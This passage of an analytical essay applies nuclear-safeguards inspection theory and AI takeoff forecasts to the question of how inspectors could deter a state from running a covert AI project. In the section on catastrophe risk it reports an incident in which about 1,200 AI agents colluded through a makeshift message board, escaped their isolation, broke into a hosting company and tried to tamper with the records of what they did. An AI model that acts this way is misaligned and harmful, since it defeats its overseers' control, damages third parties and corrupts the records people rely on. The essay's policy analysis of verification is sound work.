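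If the state can see each visit, it can also wait until the inspector has none left, as in Dresher's game, which Avenhaus and Krieger classify as a critical-time game. The idea of a critical time also appears in discussions of AI agreements as the response window, after which detecting a covert project no longer helps.

### How the IAEA sets its targets

The agency bases its targets on the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which one cannot exclude the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. These figures allow for losses in manufacture.

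The agency also estimates the "conversion time" needed to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. In the 2022 glossary this is seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The estimates assume the state has already built the facilities and tested its methods, and exclude time for transport and final assembly.

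The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary bases detection goals on these times. Inspectors should detect diversion within one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that are not in spent fuel, within three months for spent fuel, and within a year for low-enriched uranium. The agency may set longer goals for a state where it has found no sign of undeclared activities. The goals match the conversion times only roughly. A state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly visit would need 7 to 10 days to shape it and might finish weeks before the next visit.

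To decide how many items to check, the agency uses standard detection probabilities, which the 2022 glossary gives as 20 percent (low), 50 percent (medium) and 90 percent (high). Suppose that a store contains N equal items and that a state would have to take D of them to get a significant quantity. If inspectors check n items at random and recognise any that are missing or false, the detection probability is about

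p = 1 − (1 − n/N)^D.

For example, suppose a store holds 100 items, each with 2 kilograms of plutonium, and a state would need four of them for a bomb. Inspectors have to check 6 items for a 20 percent chance of detection, 16 for 50 percent and 44 for 90 percent. If one item were enough for a bomb, they would have to check 90 for a 90 percent chance. The agency warns that the real detection probability can be lower than the target, because its instruments may not recognise every false item.

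None of these calculations include the state's gain. The agency treats deterrence as an objective but calls it "essentially non-quantifiable", and says only that better detection can be expected to deter more. In 2001 it added that deterrence would also be higher the more a state wanted to avoid discovery, which roughly refers to the penalty, but the 2022 edition leaves this out.

By the simple formula, for one attempt at one store, the low standard of 20 percent deters gains up to a quarter of the penalty, and the high standard of 90 percent, up to nine times the penalty. The agency does not claim that any state's gain lies within these limits. Its targets set how hard inspectors should look, and they would be the same for a state with no interest in a bomb.

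### Ranking the routes to a bomb

IAEA inspections of Iraq's declared facilities failed to reveal a secret nuclear weapons programme, which came to light in the early 1990s. The agency responded by looking at each state as a whole. It now uses "acquisition path analysis" to work out how a state could obtain a significant quantity of nuclear material. One path might begin with spent fuel from a declared store, continue with secret reprocessing at a declared plant, and end with conversion to metal at a hidden site.

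The IAEA defines the method as technical, and excludes judgements about whether the state intends to take any of these paths. The agency adapts its inspections to six factors, which include the type of agreement the state has signed, its technical capabilities and its cooperation with inspectors, but not how much the state would value a bomb.

Listner, Canty and colleagues, in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, propose a version that includes the state's gain. They draw a network in which each link is one step, such as diverting material, importing it secretly, misusing a declared plant or running a hidden one. Experts grade each step from 0 (very attractive) to 3 (very unattractive) for technical difficulty, time and cost. The average of the three grades is the length of the link, and the length of a path is the sum of its links.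 The state's gain from a successful path is then

the length of the shortest path ÷ the length of this path.

Suppose, using invented figures, that three paths have lengths 4, 5 and 8 and gains of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, and that the penalty is 1. The detection probabilities needed to deter a state from taking them are then 50, 44 and 33 percent, respectively. Listner and colleagues include every plausible path, because a state may take a less attractive one if inspectors concentrate on the most attractive.

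This is a sensible way to divide effort among the paths open to one state. It gives little information about whether the state wants a bomb, because the gain from the most attractive path is always 1, both for a state surrounded by nuclear-armed rivals and for one with no enemies. To represent that difference, someone would have to choose a different penalty for each state, which brings back the judgement that the agency wants to avoid.

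The detection probability is also hard to estimate for hidden facilities, which are the closest nuclear counterpart to a covert AI project. Listner and colleagues suggest four methods and acknowledge problems with each. The first assumes that inspectors would do as well as in declared facilities, with a 90 percent chance of detection if they use all their measures and 45 percent if they use half. This is simple but almost impossible to check. The second counts past successes and failures, but few cases of cheating are known, and undiscovered cases can't be counted. The third applies Bayes' theorem to the available evidence, which requires a prior probability that the state is cheating. To avoid discrimination, inspectors would have to use the same prior for every state, which Listner and colleagues concede is hardly realistic. The fourth divides the inspectorate's analysis into stages and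 estimates the errors in each, but some of those errors are no easier to estimate than the detection probability itself.

### Dividing inspections between states

An inspectorate with a fixed budget must also decide how to divide it between states. Avenhaus and the mathematician Marc Kilgour found that with two states, the best division depends on how the probability of detection rises with effort. If each additional unit of effort adds less than the one before (a concave curve), the inspectorate should spread effort over both states. If each unit adds more (a convex curve), it should choose one state at random and concentrate on it.

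Two invented curves show why. Suppose that the two states have the same gain and penalty, and that spending the whole budget on one state is certain to detect any cheating there.

| Detection probability | Budget split evenly | Whole budget on one state, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of the share of the budget (concave) | 71% for each state | 50% for each state |
| Square of the share of the budget (convex) | 25% for each state | 50% for each state |

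If the threshold is 50 percent, an inspector with the convex curve deters both states by choosing at random which one to inspect, but deters neither by splitting its budget between them. The choice must stay secret until it is too late for the states to change their plans, because otherwise the state not chosen would cheat without risk.

Under the IAEA's sampling formula, each extra check adds less to the detection probability than the one before whenever a state needs to take more than one item. In the store with 100 items, raising the detection probability from 20 to 50 percent takes 10 more checks, and raising it from 50 to 90 percent takes another 28. If two states each have such a store, 22 checks in each give a 63 percent chance of detection, while 44 checks in one store chosen at random give 45 percent.

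The probability of detecting a hidden project might be a convex function of search effort, at least at first. A single unusual electricity bill proves little, but together with purchase records and the movements of engineers it may be enough to identify a site. An inspectorate that spread a small budget over many states might therefore learn too little about any of them to find a hidden site.

All this assumes that the states are equally tempted to cheat. In related work on dividing one state's material into groups, Avenhaus finds that inspectors should put more effort where cheating is more profitable, and that cheating will also be concentrated there. Applying this across states would require the inspectorate to say openly that some have more to gain from cheating than others.

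### Does a known quantity make the gain easier to estimate?

Nuclear safeguards are easier to model because the threshold is known: eight kilograms of plutonium. Inspectors can use it to work out how many items to check, and they know roughly how long a state would need to turn the material into a bomb. The state gains mostly in one step, when it has enough material, so an inspector can treat the gain as a single figure, as in the critical-time game.

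A state's gain from one bomb is still hard to estimate. It may be large for a state that fears invasion and much smaller for one that would lose its allies by building the bomb, but the significant quantity is the same for both. The IAEA has avoided this problem for decades by setting targets without estimating any state's gain. Knowing the quantity does limit the uncertainty, since what a state can do with one bomb is fairly well understood and changes little from year to year.

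Covert AI development has no comparable quantity. The amount of computing needed for a given capability falls as methods improve, so a project too small to matter today may be large enough in two years. No one can draw up a table of conversion times either, because the time from a modest lead to a decisive advantage depends on how fast takeoff is.

The parties to an AI agreement could still set a limit on computing by convention, as the IAEA does with its 8 kilograms of plutonium, and inspectors could plan their checks around it. The inspectors would then know what to look for and how many sites to visit, but not what a state would gain by exceeding the limit.

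## What a covert AI project would gain in a fast or a slow takeoff

The value of a covert AI project to a state depends on how fast AI improves once it does most AI research, and on what rivals do in the meantime.

### How long takeoff might last

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), built by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, simulates a leading AI company. In the model, takeoff starts when AI can replace the company's whole coding staff and ends with superintelligence, meaning AI that leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional at virtually every cognitive task. With the inputs preferred by Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, takeoff lasts less than a year in 26 percent of simulations and less than three years in 43 percent. Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30 and 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production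 and of the wider economy. He sees a 40 percent chance that takeoff lasts longer than three years or never finishes.

Much of this spread comes from uncertainty about whether each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes more or less time than the last. In the fastest simulations it takes less, which usually requires AI's research taste, its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, to improve faster than new ideas get harder to find. In Lifland's median case, taste alone is not enough to speed up the doublings, and each takes 20 percent longer than the one before. The doublings speed up in 38 percent of simulations, and in 17 percent each takes no more than about 70 percent as long as the one before.

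Suppose, for illustration, that the first doubling takes three months. Ten doublings would then take just under ten months if each takes 70 percent as long as the one before, or six and a half years if each takes 20 percent longer than the one before.

*TasteVal* (2026) has since tried to measure taste directly by comparing AI systems with human experts on research tasks. It finds that the systems' advantage from taste has doubled every three months since December 2025. The best system, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, beat the experts by a factor of 2.3, though the plausible range runs from 1.15 to 4.37. With this trend, the AI Futures Model gives an 88 percent probability that taste alone makes the doublings speed up, up from 51 percent. But the test uses tasks with quick, easily checked results, and taste may improve more slowly in research without such results.

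Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of computing. If algorithms become 1 percent more efficient, the rate of further improvement changes directly, because the next ideas may be harder or easier to find, and indirectly, because better algorithms produce better AI researchers. Progress accelerates by itself if the two effects together raise the rate of improvement by more than 1 percent, and fizzles out if they raise it by less.

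Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, they calculate that each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain since the launch of coding agents has been 9 percent per point, which is too low, although they think it has been rising. The estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it could easily be wrong by enough to matter.

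*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers what would happen after AI had taken over all the research. Progress would accelerate if the returns to research effort, r, were above 1 and fade if they were below 1. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of today's progress would take five weeks.

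This is compatible with the 9 percent estimate, which describes research that humans still largely direct. Chan and colleagues also think that present productivity gains are too small for an intelligence explosion. The larger disagreement is over what could limit one. Experiments need computing power, training runs can take three months or more, and some tasks may be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing mixed, and say they have no direct evidence on how much slow processes like training would matter.

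An inspector with few visits needs to know when takeoff will begin, but that date is also uncertain. METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, points out in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that one debatable input to the AI Futures Model can move the arrival of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project's own update of November 2026, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

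Other forecasts are hard to compare because they measure different intervals. In 2023 Tom Davidson, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated a median of three years between AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. In a survey of AI academics the same year, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for fully automating all occupations. The AI Futures Project takes such gaps as a sign that most experts have not thought much about the subject, which seems more likely than that they really expect a 69-year wait.

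### How much computing a hidden project needs

A fast takeoff helps a cheating state only if its hidden project can take part in it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect a state that breaks a ban on large training runs to spread the work over many sites. They suggest that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres, because several groups of, say, 5,000 chips might together carry out a large run.

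Larger projects are also easier to find. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers a state that slips tampered chips through a factory where inspectors test one in every thousand finished chips. If the test always reveals tampering, a state that slips in 1,000 chips has a 63 percent chance of being discovered. By the same formula, the chance is about 10 percent for 100 chips and 99 percent for 5,000. A smaller project therefore gains the state less but is less likely to be detected, and the state can choose the size that makes cheating most worthwhile.

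A small hidden project would probably not lack researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI matches human experts at today's running costs, a single leading company's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from a more cautious figure of 100,000. With 1 percent of the computing power needed to run a million, a hidden project could still run 10,000, more than most AI companies employ in research. But these AI researchers would also need computing power for their experiments, and small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale.

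*Agreements Have a Clock* models the pace of progress as proportional to the square root of the computing power spent on research, so a quarter of the computing power gives half the pace. More capable AI also speeds up research, by a factor of ten over the takeoff. A project at full speed takes 18 months to go from automated coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The 18 months is an assumption of the model, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

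The next table applies this rule to a hidden project that starts at automated coding while everyone else pauses. The inputs are illustrative, so the differences between rows and columns matter much more than the individual values.

| Hidden project's initial computing, as a share of a full-speed project's | Months to finish if its computing doubles every six months | Months to finish if its computing stays fixed |
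|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 | 32 |
| 25% | 27 | 63 |
| 10% | 33 | 100 |
| 1% | 51 | 317 |

If other countries were developing AI at full speed, they would finish in 18 months, and no project in the lower three rows would ever take the lead. If they have paused, even a slow project eventually gets ahead, so much of the gain from breaking the agreement comes from other countries' compliance with it. A state with a tenth of a full-speed project's computing at hidden sites needs nearly three years of undetected work if it can keep adding chips, and more than eight if it can't. Inspectors therefore have good reason to concentrate on preventing new chips from reaching hidden sites.

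The gain may also rise while the agreement lasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on the AI Futures Model with Lifland, suspects that a later takeoff would be very fast because so much computing power would have accumulated by then. If an agreement stopped research but let companies keep building data centres, a state that cheated later would have more computing power to use than one that cheated at the start.

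### How a lead becomes decisive

A three-month lead is larger when progress is faster. At the tenfold pace that Chan and colleagues describe, it equals two and a half years of progress at today's rate. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a full-speed project needs about 15 months to get halfway through takeoff and only three more to complete it, so a rival three months behind may be only halfway through when the leader finishes.

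In many models, AI capability rises towards infinity at a fixed date, which, taken literally, would make any lead decisive, however short. The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that such growth is harder to achieve than these models suggest, because the generation time, the time AI takes to produce an improved successor, must shrink rapidly towards zero. If the generation time has a minimum, growth can still be faster than exponential for a while, but a lead of a given length covers a limited number of generations. With a minimum of three months, for example, a six-month lead covers at most two generations. Each generation could still be a large improvement, so Ord expects faster feedback to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, and to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

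A state two generations ahead in AI may still be unable to dominate other states. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that winning the race would let the winner dominate the losers completely. They describe the usual reasoning for expecting dominance, which is that AI that can do most work speeds up the economy and technology, and that economic and technological superiority become military superiority.

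Each step in the reasoning takes time and could fail. New weapons need experiments, factories and specialised materials, and AI may not speed these up much. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that AI could become very good at the narrow task of improving AI while advancing much less in economically valuable work. Secrecy makes this more likely, because a hidden project, unlike a company that sells its AI, can't spend sales income on more computing or collect data from customers.

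Some kinds of superiority would depend less on factories. Chan and colleagues give cyberspace as one domain where a state might turn a modest lead into a decisive one. A covert project might seek cyber superiority first, since software is easier to hide than an arms industry.

Leads also shrink when knowledge spreads. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that a country behind the leader closes about 11 percent of the gap every month by learning from the leader's work. If nothing else changed, this would halve a lead in about six and a half months. In the model, the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress this way. Nobody has measured that share, but it suggests that much of a leader's advantage could depend on rivals not copying its work.

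A covert project could use what others publish while revealing little that they could copy. To profit from its lead, however, the state must eventually use its AI, and a cyberattack or a sudden jump in its technology may alert its rivals. By then, the lead must be large enough that they can no longer catch up.

### Measuring the gain by the chance of winning

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* turns these considerations into a simple measure of the gain, using two powers that have agreed to restrain their AI development. The value of a world in which both comply is 1. The value of winning the race without a catastrophe is U, and losing is worth 0, as is a catastrophe. Let c be the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and q the probability that the state that cheats first eventually wins. Cheating is then worth

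U·(1 − c)·q,

and the agreement is stable if this is less than 1.

Takeoff speed, hidden computing and detection affect the model only through q. If the other side discovers the cheating quickly, both resume development almost level and q stays close to 0.5. It is much higher if the cheater builds up a large lead first. The paper suggests that U might be at most 1.5 and c at least 10 percent, in which case the agreement is stable as long as q is below 0.74. According to the paper, q is unlikely to reach that level if inspections are good.

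In the inspection game, the gain G from undetected cheating is U·(1 − c)·q − 1, using the value of q without detection. If the only punishment for cheating is that the race resumes, the penalty L is 1 − U·(1 − c)·q, using the lower value of q after timely detection. If U is 1.5, c is 10 percent, and q is 0.9 without detection and 0.5 with timely detection, then G is 0.215, L is 0.325, and the deterrence threshold is 40 percent. In a slow takeoff, an undetected project might raise q only to 0.6, which is also an invented figure. G would then be −0.19, and the state would not cheat even without inspections.

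Resuming the race is a weak punishment for a state that was already losing. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a state would have a 20 percent chance of winning an open race but a 90 percent chance if it cheated undetected while its rival paused, and that U is 5 and c is 10 percent. The open race is worth 0.9 to this state, so it slightly prefers the agreement. G is 3.05 and L is 0.1, which puts the threshold at 97 percent. A state that is behind may therefore sign willingly and still be very hard to deter, unless the agreement adds other punishments.

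### Why the gain can be huge for one government and negative for another

The probability of catastrophe matters even to a state that cheats and wins the race, because it could lose control of its AI. Chan and colleagues expect that automating AI research would leave humans fewer chances to find and fix problems. A badly behaved system might also corrupt its successors.

They cite a July 2026 incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents worked on cybersecurity tests that were supposed to keep them isolated from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with records of what they had done. A covert project would be in a hurry, and could not ask outside experts to check its systems without giving itself away.

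Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use such risks to argue that racing is against the interest of even the likely winner. They add that rivals might start a preventive war if they believed a state was close to a decisive advantage. For a covert project, this danger is mostly part of the penalty, since it arises when rivals find out.

The next table shows how the gain from undetected cheating depends on what a government believes, assuming a fast takeoff with q at 0.9. The values of U come from the range in the paper on hardware guarantees, which estimates that a state would value winning at between 2 and 10 if it cared about territory and resources in proportion to their amount. The two higher catastrophe risks are inputs in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The combinations of values are invented for illustration.

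| Value of winning (U) | Gain if the risk of catastrophe is 10% | Gain if it is 25% | Gain if it is 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +0.22 | +0.01 | −0.66 |
| 2 | +0.62 | +0.35 | −0.55 |
| 10 | +7.10 | +5.75 | +1.25 |

Two governments with the same takeoff forecast and the same chips could differ greatly in what they would gain from a covert project. A government that is fairly content with the present balance of power and fears losing control of its AI would expect a net loss, so it would keep the agreement even without inspections. A government that wants dominance and thinks the risk is small would gain more than seven times what the agreement is worth to it, and even a 75 percent risk would not deter it.

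A state that is sure to win still does not benefit from cheating if the risk c is greater than 1 − 1/U. This follows from setting q to 1 in the stability condition. The paper gives the limit as 1/U, which does not follow from its own inequality. When U is 1.5, the correct limit is 33 percent, while the paper's formula would give 67 percent.

The paper also concedes that its model overstates how much a high risk protects an agreement. A state sure of winning could give up part of its lead to make its AI safer. A hidden project may have time to do this while its rivals pause, if nobody is about to discover it.

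Governments may also disagree about whether rushing is dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the opposing view, that research on controlling AI needs more capable AI, both to study and to help with the work. A government that believes this may expect to learn more about safety by pressing ahead than by pausing, so it would estimate a smaller c and a larger gain. This disagreement matters more if takeoff may be fast, because a fast takeoff raises the chance that a hidden project wins and leaves less time to find out whether its AI is under control.

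## A state that does not know which takeoff it faces

A government deciding whether to start a covert project would probably not know how fast takeoff will be, and would have to rely on the same disputed forecasts as its inspector. If the two agree on the odds, the inspector can calculate a single deterrence threshold without knowing the actual speed, because the state must also decide without knowing it.

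The payoffs in this section are invented for illustration. The penalty L is 9, and undetected cheating brings the state 1 if takeoff is slow and 91 if it is fast. For a state that knew which it faced, the thresholds would be 10 and 91 percent. Let f be the probability of a fast takeoff. The expected gain from undetected cheating is then

(1 − f)·1 + f·91 = 1 + 90f.

If the inspector is equally likely to detect cheating in either case, this figure replaces G in the formula, and the threshold becomes

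p* = (1 + 90f)/(10 + 90f).

| Probability of fast takeoff | Expected gain | Deterrence threshold | Average of the 10% and 91% thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9 | 17% | 11% |
| 10% | 10 | 53% | 18% |
| 50% | 46 | 84% | 51% |

Fast takeoff can account for most of the state's expected gain even if the state thinks it unlikely. If the state puts the chance of fast takeoff at 10 percent, the fast case contributes 9.1 of the expected gain of 10. An inspector with a detection probability of 50 percent deters the state only if the state puts that chance below about 9 percent. If the state adopted Lifland's estimate of a 30 percent chance that takeoff lasts less than a year, deterrence would require a detection probability of 76 percent.

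### Why averaging the thresholds fails

At a 10 percent chance of fast takeoff, averaging the thresholds for the two kinds of takeoff, as in the last column, gives 18 percent, which is much too low to deter cheating. A state that cheats would escape 82 percent of the time and get 10 on average when it escapes. Its expected payoff is 0.82 × 10 − 0.18 × 9, or about 6.6, so it cheats.

Averaging the thresholds fails as a shortcut because the threshold is a concave function of the gain: it rises steeply at first and then flattens out. Raising the gain from 1 to 2 raises the threshold from 10 to 18 percent. Raising it from 91 to 92 raises the threshold by less than a tenth of a percentage point, since no detection probability can exceed 100 percent. Yet the 92nd unit of gain is worth as much to the state as the second. The threshold in the fast case is only about nine times the threshold in the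 slow case, although the gain is 91 times as large. Because the function is concave, the shortcut can understate the detection probability the inspector needs but never overstate it.

The error from averaging the two thresholds grows with the gain from cheating in a fast takeoff. If that gain is 910 instead of 91, and the chance of a fast takeoff is still 10 percent, the average rises only from 18 to 19 percent, while the correct threshold rises from 53 to 91 percent.

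The threshold depends mainly on the probability of a fast takeoff multiplied by the size of the gain. A 1 percent chance of gaining 910 leads to almost the same threshold as a 10 percent chance of gaining 91. Better forecasts of takeoff speed would therefore be of limited use to the inspector without an estimate of how much a fast takeoff would be worth to the cheating state.

### If rivals cannot punish a fast winner

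The penalty may also depend on takeoff speed. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), states could respond to a serious violation by ceasing to comply themselves, imposing sanctions or export controls, withdrawing security guarantees, or attacking the offending project by cyber or military means. Sanctions take time to hurt, and a state close to a decisive advantage might expect to outlast them.

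If detection in a fast takeoff still stops the project but rivals cannot impose any penalty, the expected penalty falls from 9 to 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The threshold is the expected gain divided by the sum of the expected gain and the expected penalty, so it rises from 53 percent to 10/18.1, or 55 percent. The change is small because the state still suffers the full penalty in nine cases out of ten. If the chance of a fast takeoff were 50 percent, losing the penalty in a fast takeoff would raise the threshold from 84 to 91 percent.

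The inspector is much worse off if detection comes too late to stop a fast project, because the state then gets its 91 in a fast takeoff whatever the inspector does. With a 10 percent chance of fast takeoff, cheating is worth 10 − 9p, where p is now the detection probability in a slow takeoff. This is positive even if p is 100 percent, so no amount of inspection deters the state. At a 5 percent chance, a detection probability of 58 percent in slow takeoffs would be enough to deter it, but above 9 percent even certain detection would not. With these payoffs, the inspector needs the power to halt a fast project far more than the power to punish one.

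### When there is less time to catch a fast project

To halt a fast project, an inspector has to find it sooner than a slow one. *Agreements Have a Clock* gives a simple formula for how the probability of detection depends on time. In it, findings arrive at random while the state cheats, at an average rate of m per month, and the state escapes if none arrives within the response window of w months.

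To derive the formula, divide the window into n short intervals. The chance of a finding in each interval is about mw/n, so the chance of no finding in any of them is (1 − mw/n)^n. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−mw), and so

p = 1 − e^(−mw).

A rate of 0.1 findings a month gives a detection probability of 26 percent in three months and 91 percent in 24 months.

For a state that knows its gain, the chance of escape must be no more than L/(G + L). Taking logarithms turns this condition into

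mw ≥ ln(1 + G/L).

The left-hand side is the number of findings the inspector can expect within the window. Halving the window doubles the detection rate the inspector needs, while doubling a gain that is already large adds only about 0.7 to the required number of findings. For an inspector who already expects a large gain, misjudging the response window may therefore do more harm than misjudging the gain by the same proportion.

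Now suppose that the inspector has to find a covert project within three months if takeoff is fast and within 24 months if it is slow. The chance of fast takeoff is 10 percent, and the penalty is 9 in both cases. Let x = e^(−3m) be the chance that a fast project escapes. A slow project has to stay hidden for eight times as long, so it escapes with probability x^8. The state's expected payoffs from cheating are

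- 91x − 9(1 − x) = 100x − 9 if takeoff is fast;
- x^8 − 9(1 − x^8) = 10x^8 − 9 if takeoff is slow.

Weighting the two by 0.1 and 0.9 and setting the total to zero gives

10x + 9x^8 = 9.

The solution is x ≈ 0.779, so m ≈ 0.083, or about one finding per year of cheating. This rate catches 22 percent of fast projects and 87 percent of slow ones.

The inspector must therefore catch 80 percent of covert projects on average, compared with 53 percent when the window is the same in both cases. The rate is higher because most of the projects the inspector catches are slow ones, where a state loses less by being caught. A state that is caught loses the gain of 1 and suffers the penalty of 9 in a slow takeoff, so it ends up 10 worse off than if it had escaped, and 100 worse off in a fast one.

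The next table shows how the rate depends on the chance of fast takeoff.

| Probability of fast takeoff | Findings per month needed | Fast projects caught | Slow projects caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.009 | 3% | 19% |
| 10% | 0.083 | 22% | 87% |
| 50% | 0.57 | 82% | nearly 100% |

The rate rises almost tenfold from the first row to the second, and about sevenfold from the second to the third. By then the inspector catches nearly every slow project, so it can deter the state further only by catching more fast ones.

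This example assumes that the inspector's side can act as soon as a finding arrives, but the first evidence is likely to be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest that an inspector might then ask for clarification, investigate a particular site, demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of some computers, or impose a partial penalty. If these steps take a month, the windows shrink to two months and 23 months, and the rate the inspector needs rises from 0.083 to about 0.10 findings a month. The windows may also shrink as computing power accumulates during an agreement.

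### How punishment in slow takeoffs deters a gamble on a fast one

With a detection rate of 0.083 per month, the inspector misses nearly four out of five covert projects in a fast takeoff. The state complies anyway because it has to decide before it knows how fast takeoff will be. Cheating is worth about +69 if takeoff is fast and −7.7 if it is slow, but slow takeoff is nine times as likely, so the expected gain from cheating is about zero.

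This helps inspectors, who may have little hope of finding a well-hidden project within three months but can make up for it by being very good at finding projects that last two years. An inspector that neglected slow projects as unimportant would lose most of its power to deter fast ones.

The deterrence depends on the state not knowing how fast takeoff will be. If it learned privately that takeoff would be fast, the inspector would need 0.80 findings a month to deter it, almost ten times as many as when it is uncertain. If it were sure of a slow takeoff, 0.004 a month would be enough.

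A state could also start a project and abandon it if takeoff turns out to be slow. Suppose the state learns the speed of takeoff after three months, and inspectors cannot discover a project that has already shut down. In the slow case, the state then risks detection for three months instead of 24. Inspectors now need 0.23 findings a month, nearly three times as many as before. They could reduce this problem by looking for traces that remain after a project ends, such as records of chip purchases, and by rewarding former staff who come forward.

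An inspector may also want to limit the damage if deterrence fails. *Agreements Have a Clock* gives the rate of findings this requires as ln(1/β)/w, where β is the largest chance of success the inspector will accept. To keep a fast project's chance of success below 10 percent, the inspector in the example would need 0.77 findings a month, about nine times the rate needed to deter.

### Are cautious governments easier to deter?

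Most governments may be too risk-averse to take such a gamble. If so, a lower detection probability would be enough to deter them.

Economists have studied this question for ordinary crime. *Law, Public Enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) surveys the theory that followed Gary Becker's influential 1968 article. If offenders care only about the expected fine, the authorities can halve the chance of catching them and double the fine without weakening deterrence. If offenders are risk-averse, a large but unlikely fine deters them more than a smaller, likelier fine with the same average, so the authorities can lower the chance of catching them even further.

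Polinsky and Shavell think the opposite attitude may be particularly important for prison sentences. The first years in prison may be the worst, because of brutal treatment and stigma, and many criminals care little about years far in the future. Doubling the sentence then does not make up for halving the chance of getting caught.

States may resemble prisoners in this respect, since a state already cut off from imported chips and foreign banks has less to fear from further sanctions. In the example with a 10 percent chance of fast takeoff and equal windows, doubling the penalty from 9 to 18 lowers the threshold from 53 to 36 percent. If doubling the sanctions hurts the state only one and a half times as much, the threshold falls only to 43 percent.

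Imposing the heaviest possible penalty for every breach could also encourage larger breaches. Polinsky and Shavell use the term "marginal deterrence" for penalties that discourage offenders from choosing a more harmful act over a less harmful one. If a small covert project brought the same penalty as a large one, a state that had decided to cheat might as well build the large one, which would have a better chance of taking the lead in a fast takeoff.

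Risk aversion could also reduce the gain. Since G and L are utilities, the formula stays the same, but its inputs change. Suppose 1 and 91 measure gains in national income, and the state's utility from a gain is the square root of that gain. Its utility from a fast takeoff is then 9.5 instead of 91, and the threshold falls from 53 to 17 percent.

It is difficult to know whether states are risk-averse in this sense. O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, argues that calling a state risk-averse is often meaningless. Economists call people risk-averse if they prefer $100 for certain to an even chance of $200 or nothing. This definition works because money comes in equal units, but the aims of a government deciding whether to intervene in a war or sign a treaty usually do not. O'Neill also shows that the same preferences can look risk-seeking or risk-averse depending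 on the unit. In his example, an investor's utility rises ever faster with the interest rate on a ten-year deposit. The investor is therefore risk-seeking about the interest rate, but risk-averse about the final sum of money when the rate is above about 6 percent.

The same could happen with an AI lead. A government may value a six-month lead at more than twice a three-month lead, because only the longer one might be decisive. It is then risk-seeking about months of lead, even if it is risk-averse about territory or income. An inspector therefore learns little about the threshold from hearing that a government is cautious, unless the inspector also knows what it is cautious about.

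O'Neill proposes a definition of risk aversion that does not require measuring benefits in equal units. Roughly, a leader is risk-averse if several benefits together are worth less to the leader than the sum of what each is worth alone. By this definition, the prospect of a decisive advantage might make governments risk-seeking, since military and economic superiority reinforce each other.

According to prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they tend to be risk-averse about gains but risk-seeking about losses. A government that saw itself falling behind in AI might regard compliance as accepting a loss, and gamble to avoid it. Berejikian (2002), in *A Cognitive Theory of Deterrence*, rebuilt three standard deterrence games on prospect theory and found causes of deterrence failure that contradict the conventional account. O'Neill warns that the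 lack of equal units affects prospect theory even more than ordinary utility theory. Still, prospect theory gives inspectors a reason not to rely on a state's caution, especially if that state is behind.

### If victory is worth only so much

Because the rule considers only chance times size, it gives the same 53 percent threshold for a one-in-a-thousand chance of gaining 9,100 as for a one-in-ten chance of gaining 91. This is odd, because few governments would risk a severe penalty for a one-in-a-thousand chance, however large the gain.

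A government might value victory only up to a ceiling, because further power might be worth almost nothing to it once it was safe from attack and its people were rich. If the ceiling in the example is 20, the threshold at a 10 percent chance of fast takeoff falls from 53 to 24 percent, and it stays there no matter how large the gain from a fast takeoff is. Even if the state were certain of a fast takeoff, the threshold would be only 69 percent.

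This objection has some force, and it answers the worry about tiny chances of enormous gains, but the chance of fast takeoff still matters. With a ceiling of 20 and a 50 percent chance of fast takeoff, the threshold is 54 percent, so an inspector that detects violations with 50 percent probability would still fail. The wide range of values for winning in the model of hardware guarantees suggests that the ceiling also differs between governments. An inspector that counts on a low ceiling is relying on the other side's ambitions to stay modest, perhaps through several changes of leader.

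### Cheating out of fear

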